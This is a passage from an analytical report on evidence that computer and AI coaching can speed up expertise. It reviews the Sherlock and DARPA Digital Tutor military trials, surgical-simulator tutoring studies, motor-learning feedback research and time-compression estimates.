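It also matters how quickly a person can find out that a suggestion is wrong. A programmer can rerun the code in seconds, so even a mediocre adviser can help produce working code after enough attempts. Other work gives far less feedback. The physicists who measured sapphire crystals spent days on tiny changes, and a process that runs for weeks and fails only at the end allows very few attempts. In such work, either the adviser has to be right early on or the person has to be able to tell when it is wrong.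 On the exercises where the chatbot's reasoning failed, the Turkish pupils did worse than pupils who had only a textbook, so they apparently could not tell.

Of all Parker's points, the warning about lost expertise is the one better models address least, and they may make it more relevant. People who rarely see the AI fail have little reason to check its work and little practice at recovering from errors. Employers have to worry about this because their staff must cope for years. Someone with a single task needs this expertise only if the AI makes a mistake it cannot correct, refuses to continue or becomes unavailable before the task is done, and each of these is more likely over several months than over an afternoon.

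A trial could measure how much this matters by leaving the AI switched on, introducing a fault that isn't in any manual, and counting how many novices finish the job. It would also need a comparison group that actually works without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, about 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the next pilot despite explicit warnings.

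## Has computer coaching ever replaced years of experience in a technical job?

Computer coaching has replaced years of experience on some tests of fault-finding. Around 1990, Air Force technicians with an average of less than three years in the job practised with Sherlock, a tutor for aircraft electronics, and then did about as well as colleagues with roughly ten years. In 2012, Navy recruits who had just finished a 16-week course with software called the Digital Tutor solved twice as many network faults as technicians with more than nine years' experience.

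Both results apply more narrowly than they seem to. The Air Force trainees already knew the job and took spoken or written tests. The Navy recruits had human instructors every day, and the results cover only 12 recruits.

### Practice on a machine that seldom breaks

When a piece of electronics from an F-15 fighter seems faulty, technicians connect it to a test station. This large machine sends the unit the signals it would get in the aircraft and measures its output. Sometimes the fault is in the station itself, where it is hard to find because very little of what the station does is visible.

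Trainees get little practice at this. Gott (1995), in *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs*, explains that stations seldom break, and when they do, the faults come in no useful order. The shop's first duty is also to keep aircraft flying, so, as Parker notes, the most experienced people usually take the difficult repairs.

Sherlock gave trainees 34 simulated faults in a fixed order. They saw the station's front panels on screen, used menus to choose which part to investigate, took measurements by selecting points on a circuit diagram, and swapped suspect parts. They could ask for hints at five levels, from a reminder of what they had done so far to detailed instructions for the next step.

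The Air Force laboratory and the University of Pittsburgh based the tutor on years of research into how technicians think, which included observing and interviewing hundreds of them. They divided the skill into knowing how the equipment works, knowing how to carry out each procedure, and deciding what to do next. Experts seldom explain how they decide what to do next. A technician may have to choose between an easy measurement that rules out little and an awkward one that rules out faults in half the station, and an onlooker sees the choice but not the reason for it.

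The second version, Sherlock 2, added a comparison of the trainee's steps with an expert's after each problem. Trainees could also read the expert's reasons for each step, and they criticised their own solution before seeing the software's assessment. Gott believes this review helped a good deal, but no trial compared the tutor with and without it.

### Two trials of Sherlock

The first trial took place at two F-15 bases. Researchers gave 32 technicians a test in which they talked through how they would find a fault, and paired those with similar scores. They randomly chose one of each pair to use Sherlock. These 16 technicians spent an average of 20 hours on it over about three weeks, while the others continued their usual on-the-job training.

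Before the tutoring, the tutored group averaged 56 points and the control group 53. Afterwards, the tutored group was about 20 points ahead and scored about the same as a group of skilled technicians with nine and a half years' experience. The testers did not know who had used the tutor. When they tested everyone again five to six months later, the tutored group was still about 15 points ahead.

Most trials of language-model tutors have no delayed test like this one. But the technicians had returned to a shop where they could use what they had learned, so the result does not show how long the skill would last without practice.

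Gott reports a second trial, which tested Sherlock 2 at three bases. It compared 18 tutored technicians with 23 who did not use the tutor, and with 13 masters who averaged more than ten years in the job. The first two groups averaged 33 months' experience. Gott calls the study a controlled experiment but does not explain how technicians ended up in the tutored or untutored group.

| Test | Tutored | Untutored | Masters |
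|---|---|---|---|
| First spoken problem | 95 | 59 | 85 |
| Second spoken problem | 91 | 58 | 86 |
| Paper test | 87 | 75 | 86 |
| Spoken problem, unfamiliar equipment | 82 | 55 | 91 |
| Paper test, unfamiliar equipment | 80 | 72 | 88 |

The first row is the most striking because the tutored technicians beat people with over three times their experience, but that result depends on a single fault. Untutored technicians' scores on that problem had a standard deviation of 37 points, compared with 5 for the tutored group. Some untutored technicians therefore probably did as well as the masters while others got almost nowhere, and the tutor may have mainly helped the weakest. On the paper test, which did not depend on one or two problems or on an examiner's judgement, the tutored group led by 12 points instead of 36.

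The last two rows measure transfer to a machine that was new to the technicians, which the researchers called Frankenstation. Tutored technicians again did much better than untutored ones, by 0.96 SD on the spoken problem and 0.76 SD on the paper test, so they had learned more than the answers to Sherlock's own faults. But this time the masters did better than the tutored group, which had closed about three quarters of the gap to them on the spoken problem and half of it on the paper test. Long experience seems to have mattered more when the equipment was unfamiliar.

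Gott also found that the two groups took about the same number of steps, but the tutored technicians investigated fewer parts and made more voltage measurements, which are harder to take and interpret. They also replaced far fewer parts on a guess, which technicians tend to do when they have run out of ideas. Unsafe actions were the only kind of error that did not fall significantly.

### What the Sherlock trainees already had

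The participants had already spent two or three years in the shop and could connect a unit, use a meter and read a circuit diagram. Sherlock gave them concentrated practice at the rarest and hardest part of their job. Its trials are therefore good evidence that a coach can speed up the later part of an apprenticeship, but they provide almost no evidence about the beginning.

Nobody had to repair a real station in either trial. The spoken test lets researchers examine a technician's decisions closely without tying up expensive equipment, but a person can correctly name the point to measure and still put the probe in the wrong place. Leaving out the physical work may matter little here because the decisions are the hard part of this job, but it would matter much more in work that depends on touch.

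The trainees also talked to experts. Gott saw some of them take a Sherlock problem to the masters in the shop for a fuller explanation, and others ask for a second opinion because the tutor's advice seemed too narrow. Those conversations may have added to the gain.

Using Sherlock for 20 to 25 hours is often said to have improved performance on rare, difficult faults as much as four years of work. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) repeats this estimate, which depends on how quickly technicians improve without a tutor. The estimate applies only to those faults, not to everything a technician learns in four years.

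IMAT is a Navy sonar trainer. In a trial at sea, two days of training with a laptop version increased the area that a submarine could effectively search by a factor of 10.5. Unlike the Sherlock results, this one comes from real operations. But the trial measured how well a crew and its equipment search, and did not compare new operators with experienced ones, so it cannot show how many years of experience the training replaced.

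### Recording the best tutors

The Digital Tutor was more ambitious because it started with people who had no experience. It came from DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, which looked at technical training across the armed forces and chose the Navy's information systems technicians as one of its main targets. About 2,000 new sailors trained for this job each year, yet ships still sent about 5,000 problems a year to civilian experts on shore because their own technicians could not solve them.

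DARPA's contractor spent about half the money on human teaching. It used half-hour lessons to audition experts in parts of the subject, looking for those who were good at teaching one person at a time. The 24 who passed taught a 16-week course to 15 new sailors, almost entirely one to one, while the developers recorded everything. Usually one of the same tutors then worked with a software engineer to turn the recordings into lessons. They tested each piece of the software and revised it until it taught well enough.

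The finished tutor explained an idea and then set a problem on the real software that ships used. It followed what the learner did and asked questions about it, but rarely gave an answer or a direct hint. When learners were stuck, it made them explain why something had or had not happened, and it left learners to find their own careless mistakes. The tutor could interpret short typed answers but did not attempt open conversation, and it called a human when it could not handle a situation.

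All learners spent about a week on each topic, and those who understood it faster got harder problems. The designers chose 16 weeks because the Navy already allowed that long for initial training. They wanted to find out how much people could learn in that time, not how soon they could reach a given standard.

Sailors used the tutor for about six hours a day and then spent two hours in a study hall with an instructor. Over 16 five-day weeks, that is about 480 hours with the software and 160 in the study hall. Pupils in the Nigerian trial had only about 13 hours of tutoring. The Navy's results may owe as much to the amount of practice as to the quality of the coaching.

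### Two and a half days of broken networks

In March and April 2012, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises the Defense Department, tested the complete course in San Diego. IDA had not built the tutor, although DARPA paid for the evaluation. It compared three groups of 12:

- recruits who had just finished the 16 weeks
- recruits who had just finished 35 weeks of classroom and laboratory training
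- technicians from the fleet with an average of 9.6 years' experience.

The main exercise was fault-finding. Each group formed four teams of three, as technicians would on a ship, and worked for two and a half days on networks that the examiners had deliberately broken. In one example, the team learned only that a Lieutenant Sulu was not receiving email. The cause was a false route on the mail server, which sent some of its traffic to the wrong place. The team had to find and delete the route and record what it had done.

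| Measure | Digital Tutor | 35-week course | Fleet technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 140 | 87 | 100 |
| Problems solved | 104 (74%) | 33 (38%) | 52 (52%) |
| "Hard" problems solved, of those attempted | 65% | 17% | 33% |
| Attempts that left a harmful change | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| Knowledge test (about 350 points) | 272 | 164 | 132 |
| Interview with experts (0 to 5) | 2.65 | 2.11 | 1.93 |
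| Security exercise | 44% | 45% | 69% |

The tutored teams attempted more problems and solved a larger share of them at every level of difficulty. They were the only teams to try any of the five hardest problems, and they solved three.

They also did less damage to the networks they worked on, which matters because about a fifth of the fault reports from Navy ships come from changes that technicians made. *DARPA Digital Tutor* (Morrison and Fletcher, 2012), an earlier draft report on the same assessment, is the source of the percentages for harmful changes and reports the difference as highly significant. The 2014 report scores each change by severity and compares whole teams. Its overall difference just misses significance, although its summary table lists the difference as highly significant. The direction of the effect is clear, but four teams in each group are too few to measure its size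 precisely.

The reports also give very different effect sizes for the main result. In 2012, Morrison and Fletcher put the tutored teams' lead over the fleet technicians at 0.85 SD. In 2014, Fletcher and Morrison put it at 4.19 SD, which would be one of the largest effects in the history of education. Both figures come from the same scores, but the first divides the lead by how much scores varied from problem to problem, and the second by how much total scores varied between teams, which was far less. Neither is comparable with effect sizes from school trials, which divide by the spread between individual learners. The number of problems solved is a better guide, and the tutored teams solved twice as many as the fleet technicians.

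The gap appeared more modest in the interviews. Panels of three senior Navy experts questioned each person on six topics and gave scores, where 5 meant the person knew at least as much as the panel. The only 5s went to one recruit with no earlier experience in the field, who received three. The tutored group averaged 2.65, about halfway up the scale. Those graduates knew more about these topics than the fleet technicians, but most were still far below the panel's level. The panels could recognise the fleet technicians by their age and rank.

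### Who took the test

The 12 tutored sailors came from two classes of 20. Fletcher and Morrison write that six were "drawn" from each class but don't explain how. Almost everyone in those classes also took the knowledge test, and according to Morrison and Fletcher, the 12 who went to San Diego beat the 26 who did not by 62 points, or 1.73 SD. Random selection would almost never produce a gap that large, so the 12 were probably the better students or had some extra preparation.

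The scores of the other 26 students give a fairer picture of the course. These students beat the fleet technicians by 71 points and the tested graduates of the 35-week course by 43, which are still large leads but smaller than the chosen 12's leads of 133 and 105. The other 26 did no fault-finding exercise, but they would probably have done less well at it than the chosen 12. In an earlier assessment, tutored students with higher knowledge scores also tended to be better at finding faults (a correlation of 0.64).

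The 35-week graduates were also an atypical sample, because they were the first 12 in a class of 30 to pass a certification exam. Selecting them this way seems to have made little difference, since they scored about the same on the knowledge test as 17 others from the same programme.

Fletcher (2018), in *Adapting Learning with Digital Tutoring*, states that the Navy assigned recruits to the two courses at random, which neither earlier report mentions. The two groups had similar scores on the armed forces' entrance test, with the classroom group slightly higher, so the tutored recruits were not obviously cleverer. But random assignment would help only if the researchers had then tested everybody or a random sample, which they did not.

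Nine years of experience can't be assigned at random, so that comparison depends on which fleet technicians took part. The 2014 report describes them as the people their shipmates went to for help, while the 2012 draft calls them "representative" technicians with an average of 9.1 years of experience. It is unclear from the two accounts whether the recruits beat the best technicians in port or average ones, and beating the best would be much more impressive.

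In a different assessment in November 2010, 20 sailors who had completed seven weeks with an unfinished version of the tutor took a fault-finding test individually, as did 20 graduates of a 19-week classroom course. The tutored sailors averaged 26.6 out of 75 points, and the classroom graduates averaged 5.7. This is better evidence that the tutor taught the skill, because the groups were larger and the sailors had no teammates to depend on. But many of the classroom graduates scored zero, so almost any course with a lot of practice at solving faults might have beaten theirs.

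### A test that suited the course

IDA took the faults from a database of about 20,000 requests for help that ships had sent to experts on shore. This made the exercise realistic, but it probably also put the fleet technicians at a disadvantage, because the database contained only problems that people like them had failed to solve, not the faults that experienced technicians fix every day without asking for help.

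The course also closely matched the test. The tutor's developers had known since 2009 what kind of fault the examiners would use, and they built the course around solving such faults on the same software. They contributed some of the knowledge test's questions, although IDA and the Navy reviewed every question. Their staff also ran the equipment during the exercise. None of this is improper in job training, which aims to prepare people for specific tasks.

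The claim that the tutor replaced nine years of experience can only be a limited one, because the assessment did not measure how well fleet technicians look after one ship's systems, deal with its officers, order parts or supervise juniors. Morrison and Fletcher describe the tutor's graduates as still novices in Navy culture and leadership. The knowledge test was a closed-book exam on the whole subject, which the recruits had just finished studying. Fletcher and Morrison accept that this put technicians who had specialised for years at a disadvantage.

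The fault-finding exercise is harder to dismiss. Teams could use reference materials and their own notes, and working in threes let people with different specialities help one another, but the fleet teams still solved only half as many problems as the recruits. Their performance is an achievement for recruits who had started from nothing 16 weeks before, even if the chosen 12 were the best of their year.

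### The people around the software

Human instructors remained a large part of the course. They answered questions when the software signaled that help was needed, kept order and ran the daily study hall for groups of about five. At the end of the week, an expert, who Fletcher says was one of the tutor's senior designers, often joined to review the most difficult material.

The instructors also taught the recruits to work with hardware, which Fletcher and Morrison describe as a "tactile" part of the job that people have to teach directly. The software therefore taught recruits to diagnose and configure systems, but not to handle the machines. No group used the tutor without the instructors, so nobody knows how much the instructors contributed to the result.

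Instructors alone do not explain it, however. After four weeks with an early version, 20 tutored sailors averaged 126 points on a knowledge test, while ten of the school's instructors averaged 96. The instructors could hardly have taught the sailors everything they knew, though the visiting experts could have taught them some of it.

The 12 graduates of the human-tutored course that preceded the software averaged 144 points on two parts of the same knowledge test in 2009. The 12 Digital Tutor graduates averaged 158 on those parts in 2012. That difference could be due to chance. The groups were small, and one may have consisted of unusually good students, but there is no sign that much was lost when software replaced 24 carefully chosen tutors.

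### Why the security result was different

The fleet technicians came first only in the security exercise, in which teams had to find and correct weaknesses in a network, such as compromised passwords. They earned 69 percent of the points, compared with 44 percent for the tutored teams and 45 percent for the 35-week graduates. With so few teams, the difference between the fleet and tutored groups was not statistically significant, but the sailors with human tutors had also done worse than fleet technicians on security in 2009.

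Fletcher and Morrison attribute the weak result in security to the human tutoring that the developers had to copy. The expert who was meant to teach the topic was called away soon after the human course began. The replacements knew less, were less skilled as tutors, and taught much of the topic in lectures. On this view, the weak result supports the method, because how well the software taught a topic depended on the quality of the tutoring it was modeled on.

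That may be true, but the 35-week graduates' programme included preparation for a security certificate, and they did no better than the tutored teams. Perhaps neither course taught security well. This part of the job may also depend more on experience than the others do, in which case a better tutor would have helped less than the designers hoped. One exercise lasting about half a day is not enough to show which of these explanations is right.

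This kind of tutor depended heavily on experts. The developers needed years of access to people who were willing to teach and be recorded, and when one of those people left, the gap was still unfilled three years later. The developers could not have built such a tutor in a field whose experts refused to teach.

### Veterans, jobs and later use

The assessment ended soon after the recruits finished their course. In 2012, Morrison and Fletcher wanted the graduates tested again after 12 to 18 months, and wanted to know whether ships with tutored technicians reported fewer faults. Fletcher's 2018 account includes neither result, so it contains no evidence that Digital Tutor graduates retained their skills. Such evidence has been published for Sherlock.

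In a follow-up with military veterans, the developers extended the course to 18 weeks and adapted it to civilian work. Of the 100 veterans who began it, 97 finished, and nobody dropped out for academic reasons. Fletcher reports that all 77 graduates who looked for work found it, at an average salary of $73,000, which was typical of technicians with three to five years' experience. The numbers vary between accounts. A summary by the Institute for Defense Analyses lists 86 job-seekers, and in the 2014 report one job-seeker had not found work.

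These are good results, particularly since only about one in eight of the veterans had taken an earlier course in the subject. Employers' willingness to hire the graduates is also a useful check from outside the Navy. But salaries don't measure skill directly, and Fletcher describes no comparison group. The veterans were also able and fairly well educated. Their average score on the armed forces' entrance test was at about the 87th percentile, and 44 of the 101 accepted for training had a bachelor's degree, so some would have found good jobs after an ordinary course.

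The Navy News Service reported that 18 students had graduated from the first Digital Tutor course at the Navy's school in Pensacola, Florida. Acuitus, which developed the tutor, has since offered an IT course to the public, and advertises that its graduates' salaries have risen by an average of 14 percent a year over five years. This is a company's claim about its own customers, and it has the same weakness as the veterans' salary figures.

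Other developers have had trouble building on the work. In the online notes *DARPA Digital Tutor*, Matuschak complains that the 2014 report gives too little detail about the design for others to copy it, and that Fletcher's later papers mostly repeat the report. This kind of tutor was also expensive to build, because expert programmers had to write it almost entirely by hand, one subject at a time. Fletcher and Morrison doubted that teachers without programming skills could ever do it. By 2018, the University of Memphis and the US Army were working on shared software, called GIFT, to make such tutors cheaper to build. Fletcher thought the technology was ready for wider use but that nobody had worked out how to get it out of the laboratory.

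Language models remove much of the cost of writing a tutor by hand. Testing the sequence of problems and providing real networks for learners to break and repair would still cost money.

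## Can an AI coach teach skills of the hand?

The Digital Tutor taught Navy recruits to find faults in networks, but human instructors had to teach them to handle the hardware. The best evidence on whether software can coach manual work comes from surgical simulators. In randomised trials, medical students practised with a software coach for one short session, and experts then rated their technique about as highly as that of students taught by human instructors. But the simulators measured every movement and force, which few workplaces can do, and the evidence for coaching from an ordinary camera is much weaker.

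### How a simulator measures technique

Most of these trials used NeuroVR, a simulator for brain surgery. The student sees a three-dimensional picture of a brain with a tumour and holds two handles, whose resistance imitates the feel of tissue. One handle controls an aspirator, which sucks tissue away, and the other controls forceps. The student tries to remove the whole tumour with as little bleeding and damage to healthy tissue as possible.

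Because the brain is simulated, the computer can measure exactly what a teacher could only estimate, such as how hard the forceps press, how far apart the two tips are and how fast the tissue is bleeding. Researchers at McGill University in Montreal recorded neurosurgeons and medical students on the simulator and trained a neural network to tell them apart. The Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS) that resulted rates the operator five times a second on a scale from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). A five-minute operation produces about 1,500 ratings, and their average is the student's score. Senior experts score above 0.33, and scores below 0 are in the novice range.

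A student can't tell from a single score what to change, so the software also compares each measurement with the experts' usual values. In *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025) counted an error only when a measurement stayed more than one standard deviation from the expert benchmark for more than a second. A student who pressed too hard for that long heard a spoken correction.

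An older measure, the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), uses ratings by human experts. They watch a video of the operation without knowing how the student trained, and rate six aspects of it from 1 to 7, including respect for tissue and economy of movement. ICEMS can detect differences in force that no viewer would notice, but an expert can give credit for a sensible plan, which software may miss.

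### Software against human instructors

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022) tested an early McGill tutor on 70 medical students with no surgical experience. Each student did five practice operations of five minutes, with five-minute breaks, and then a more complex 13-minute operation to test whether the skill transferred.

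During the breaks, 23 students got feedback from the tutor, which covered only four measurements. It started with bleeding and the maximum force of the forceps, and students had to reach expert level on both before it moved on to the distance between the instruments and the acceleration of the forceps. Another 24 students got feedback from one of two senior trainee neurosurgeons. Because of the pandemic, these instructors watched the screen remotely, and chose their comments from a prepared list. The remaining 23 students got no feedback and used the breaks to reflect on their performance and set goals.

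All three groups started close to −0.57 on the ICEMS scale. By the last practice operation, the students with the software averaged 0.14, those with an instructor −0.62 and those without feedback −0.56. In the realistic operation, the software group scored 0.53 points higher than the instructor group. Judging by the reported margins of error, this gap was more than 2 SD, which would exceed Bloom's famous result.

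The experts who rated the videos of that operation saw far less difference. They gave the software group an average of 4.63, the instructor group 4.40 and the group without feedback 3.86. The software group's lead over the instructor group was only about 0.2 SD and could easily be due to chance. Its lead over the group without feedback was roughly 0.7 SD, which just missed statistical significance. Both kinds of coaching clearly improved the ratings for respect for tissue and economy of movement.

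The two measures gave different results partly because each favoured a different group. The tutor taught four of the 16 measurements that go into the ICEMS score. The instructors taught all six OSATS categories and did not know what the software measured. Fazlollahi and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The tutor's students also improved on eight measurements that it did not teach, so they learned more than how to meet four targets. But ICEMS detected no progress in the instructor group, although experts could see some, so it is a poor measure of human teaching.

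The experts' ratings are therefore the fairer comparison, and on those the software did about as well as a remote instructor working from a script. It also saved instructors about 53 hours over 13 weeks.

Remote, scripted teaching is a weak form of apprenticeship, so the McGill group next tried instructors in the same room. *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) compared them with ICEMS feedback during the operation in a trial of 97 trainees. The results were similar. On the software's score, students with the software were 0.33 points ahead of those with an instructor, but experts rated the two groups almost equally, at 4.30 and 4.11. That lead probably comes from the practice operations, because Giglio and colleagues mention that their laboratory's earlier ICEMS trial found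 no significant difference in the realistic operation.

### An instructor who can see the data

The instructors in both trials had to judge by eye, while the software had exact measurements. Giglio and colleagues tested what happens when an instructor has the measurements too. They randomly assigned 88 medical students to three kinds of coaching and analysed the results of 87, of whom 38 percent had done a surgical placement or shadowed a surgeon. Each student learned from one of these:

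- the software's voice
- an instructor who watched for the software's alerts and read out exactly the same words
- an instructor who saw the same alerts but could explain the problem in any way.

In a 90-minute session, students did six practice operations and then the realistic one. They received coaching in only four of the six practice operations, for a total of 20 minutes.

In the last coached operation, students with the scripted instructor scored 0.23 points higher than the software group, and those with the free instructor scored 0.26 points higher. In the realistic operation, students averaged −0.35 with the software, −0.32 with the scripted instructor and −0.14 with the free one. The free instructor's students outscored the software group by 0.20 points, or about 0.7 SD, and also caused less risk of bleeding and injury. They did better even though they were more frustrated than the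 software group and found the task more demanding.

A commentary in the same journal, *Intelligent, Human-Centric Delivery Is Needed to Maximize AI* (Pugh, Alikhani and Rodman, 2025), concludes that "delivery matters" because a human voice helped even when the words were the same. This holds for the last coached operation. The commentary also says the scripted instructor did better in the realistic operation, but the difference was 0.03 points and not significant. In the harder task, the benefit came from the freedom to explain.

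Even that conclusion depends on very few teachers. One trainee neurosurgeon taught every student in the free group, while two others taught the scripted group, so the first may have been a better teacher. The trial also had no group that practised without coaching, so it cannot show how much the students would have improved on their own.

Sun and Liu's 2025 trial, conducted outside McGill, also compared AI with human teaching. Of the 124 third-year students, 41 had an AI tutor called MetaGP-SurGED, 41 had a human tutor and 42 taught themselves. Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* that experts rated the AI group at 3.90 and the human-tutored group at 4.20, not a significant difference. Their summary gives neither the practice time nor a transfer test, so the trial adds little evidence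 about how fast the students learned or how far the skill carried over.

| Trial | Students | Who taught the comparison group | AI group's lead on ICEMS | Experts' rating, AI against human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fazlollahi and colleagues | 70 | Remote instructor | +0.53 | 4.63 and 4.40 |
| Yilmaz and colleagues | 97 | Instructor in the room | +0.33 | 4.30 and 4.11 |
| Giglio and colleagues | 87 | Instructor reading the AI's words | −0.03 | Not measured |
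| Giglio and colleagues | 87 | Instructor using the AI's data freely | −0.20 | Not measured |
| Sun and Liu | 124 | Human tutor | Not measured | 3.90 and 4.20 |

Students coached by the software outperformed those taught by instructors on the software's own score only when the instructors could not see its data. Part of that lead must come from teaching to the test, because anyone who knows what the score measures can train students to raise it. But force and bleeding also matter in real operations, and an instructor without measurements of them may not notice that a student is pressing too hard.

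In Giglio's trial, all three groups still scored in the novice range in the realistic operation. The students in Fazlollahi's trial scored above that range in practice but stayed well short of the senior experts' score of 0.33, and they stopped improving after the third round of feedback.

### Why two reviews of the same field disagree

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, came out in 2026. In June, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) reported a small advantage for AI in experts' ratings (0.20 points) and no clear difference in ICEMS scores. In September, Shah and colleagues found no clear difference on either measure.

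The two reviews pooled different sets of studies, though both include Fazlollahi's and Giglio's trials. Hanna and colleagues searched up to August 2025 and also included Yilmaz's trial and a 2019 pilot study of 72 medical interns in Taiwan who learned to stitch artificial skin. Shah and colleagues searched up to March 2026 and also included Sun and Liu's trial. They accepted only randomised trials of students in their first three years, which rules out the Taiwanese study. They probably left out Yilmaz's trial because it included fourth-year students.

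The advantage for AI in the June review comes mostly from one Taiwanese study, which carries 80 percent of the weight. Hanna and colleagues consider that study at high risk of bias, mainly because of how it assigned people to groups. Its course also combined AI with expert teaching, so it provides little evidence about AI alone. The advantage is no longer significant if any one of the review's three studies is left out.

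The pooled ICEMS scores are even less informative. In the September review, the AI group was 0.76 points ahead in Fazlollahi's trial and 0.12 behind in Giglio's. The pooled result of 0.32 is halfway between the two, so it doesn't describe either trial well. Shah and colleagues estimate that 99 percent of the variation between these results reflects real differences between the trials, and advise readers to treat the average with considerable caution. Hanna and colleagues got an average of 0.25, which fell to zero when they removed Fazlollahi's trial.

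Some of the variation may come from combining different tests. The 0.76 figure is the gap in the last practice operation of Fazlollahi's trial, whereas the gap in the realistic operation was 0.53. Hanna and colleagues report a negligible difference for Yilmaz's trial, but Yilmaz and colleagues report that the AI group led by 0.33. The June review therefore probably combined practice scores from one trial with realistic-operation scores from another. It also describes Giglio's software as writing a report after each operation, but the software alerted instructors during the operation.

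Neither review shows that AI and human coaching are equally good, because neither ran an equivalence test like StudentBench's. The surgical trials had about 20 to 40 students per group, so they could easily have missed a real advantage for either side.

### Feedback that learners come to rely on

A coach that comments on every mistake can help during practice but leave the learner worse off later. Motor-learning researchers call this the guidance hypothesis. If feedback follows every movement, people use it to correct the next attempt and never learn to feel for themselves whether the movement was right.

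*Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Motor Skill Learning* (Winstein and Schmidt, 1990) reports the classic experiment. People practised moving a lever in a set pattern. Some saw their error after every attempt, while others saw it after about half their attempts, less and less often as practice went on. Both groups did about equally well during practice. A day later, without feedback, the people who had seen their errors less often were more accurate.

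Later experiments did not always produce the same result. In *Frequent Feedback Enhances Complex Motor Skill Learning* (1998), Wulf, Shea and Matschiner found that frequent feedback helped people learn slalom movements on a ski simulator. Wulf and Shea later argued that principles from simple laboratory movements may not apply to complex skills, where a beginner has so much to attend to that extra help is useful. Surgery with two instruments seems closer to skiing than to moving a lever, which is a reason not to assume that constant coaching harms how people learn it.

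The surgical trials give weak evidence both for and against the idea that students come to depend on coaching. In Giglio's trial, the groups with a human instructor lost their significant lead in overall score in the sixth practice operation, as soon as the coaching stopped. The guidance hypothesis predicts this, although Giglio and colleagues suspect tiredness. But the students with the free instructor were ahead again in the realistic operation, which was also uncoached, so they had not become wholly dependent on coaching.

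Showing whether the skill lasts would require a test on another day, but these trials tested students within the same session. Fazlollahi and colleagues describe their realistic operation as a measure of "skill retention", but students did it minutes after practising. Pugh and colleagues worry that language models tuned to please their users will remove "desirable difficulty", the struggle thought to make learning last.

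Beginners can also make progress in some manual skills without a coach. Hanna and colleagues summarise a German trial in which 150 medical and dental students learned to stitch, some from a tutor and others from recorded lessons. After an hour of practice, the students without feedback had also reached an adequate level, at least judging by the number of stitches they completed.

### From sensors to cameras

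ICEMS could coach students because it had exact measurements from the simulator and recordings of neurosurgeons to compare them with. Most manual work has neither. AI-guided ultrasound had a similar advantage, since the software received the same image as the operator. Someone learning a manual skill at home or at a workbench usually has, at best, a phone camera.

In *Explainable AI for Automated User-specific Feedback in Surgical Skill Acquisition*, Gomez, Seenivasan and colleagues (2025) tried to coach stitching from ordinary colour video. They filmed 12 medical students, who had all tried stitching before, closing cuts in a practice skin pad. The software located the student's hands and tools, identified the current step of the stitch, and estimated how far each hand was turned and the gap between thumb and index finger. It compared these estimates with the same measurements for five experts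 and picked the three largest differences. For each difference, the student saw a short clip of an expert and a sentence explaining, for example, that the right hand was turned further than the experts'. The comparison group watched an expert complete a whole stitch, without any explanation.

After the feedback, the AI group's hand positions moved closer to the experts' on average, while the comparison group's moved further away. With about six students in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). Even a clearer result would have been hard to interpret, because the researchers measured how closely the students' hands resembled the experts', not the quality of the stitches.

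Gomez and colleagues list several reasons why the coaching may have failed. A single camera in front of the student missed some hand movements, and the software ignored depth, so it could misjudge distances. Poor light or a tool in front of a finger could make the software mistake one action for another. The students may also have been too inexperienced to use such detailed advice, since they were still learning the basic movements and had only four attempts.

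Recognising the action is a problem for other systems too. Hanna and colleagues describe a 2025 model that identified the stages of stitching under a microscope from five-second clips. It was right about 84 percent of the time on new clips, so a coach relying on it could have given advice about the wrong step for roughly one clip in six.

Video works better when the task is standard and the result is easy to see. In another study in the same review, software used video to pass or fail trainees on basic keyhole surgery exercises, based on time, control of the object and whether they had dropped anything. Its decisions closely matched those of expert examiners. This makes it useful for assessment, but trainees who fail still need to know what to do differently.

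Video has also helped surgeons who already knew how to operate. In a Chinese trial, 18 novice surgeons each removed five gallbladders under supervision. Software analysed video of each operation and wrote a report, and one group had half-hour coaching sessions based on these reports. Surgeons in that group improved more in performance and safety than those who studied alone. No group had coaching without the reports, so the coaching itself may have mattered more than the software's analysis.

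General-purpose models may detect more in an image than these specialised systems, and the UK AI Security Institute found that they answer questions about a novice's photograph well. But even a better model can't recover information that the picture doesn't contain. For example, a trainee technician who fits a plug to a network cable has to put eight thin wires in the right order and squeeze the plug shut. A photograph shows the order of the wires by their colours, but not how hard the trainee squeezed. A cheap cable tester will reveal a bad connection within seconds, and the trainee can report the result to the coach.

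A quick test of the finished work can therefore make up for some of the missing sensors, but some tasks have no such test. When the Moscow physicist greased the thread for the sapphire measurements, a camera would not have shown how much grease the thread picked up.

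## How much time does a learning gain save?

In the surgical trials, as in most trials of tutoring, every group had the same practice time and the researchers compared their scores. An apprentice, by contrast, has to reach a set standard, however long that takes. The relevant measure is then the compression factor, which is the time needed to reach the standard without the coach divided by the time needed with it. This can't be calculated from an effect size alone. In older studies that measured time directly, teaching software had factors of roughly 1.4 to 1.8. Much larger ratios, such as "25 hours for four years", mostly reflect how rarely people get to practise a task at work.

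### Studies that measured time

The early trial of the LISP programming tutor gives a compression factor directly, because all its groups did about equally well on the final test. Students on their own took 26.5 hours, and students with the software took 15:

26.5 / 15 = 1.8

For students with a human tutor, the factor was 2.3.

*Cost-Effectiveness of Computer-Based Instruction in Military Training* (Orlansky and String, 1979) examined training in the armed forces, where the saving was smaller. According to a research summary from the Clinton White House, trainees reached the same level of competency in 30 percent less time than with standard methods, a factor of about 1.4 (1 / 0.7).

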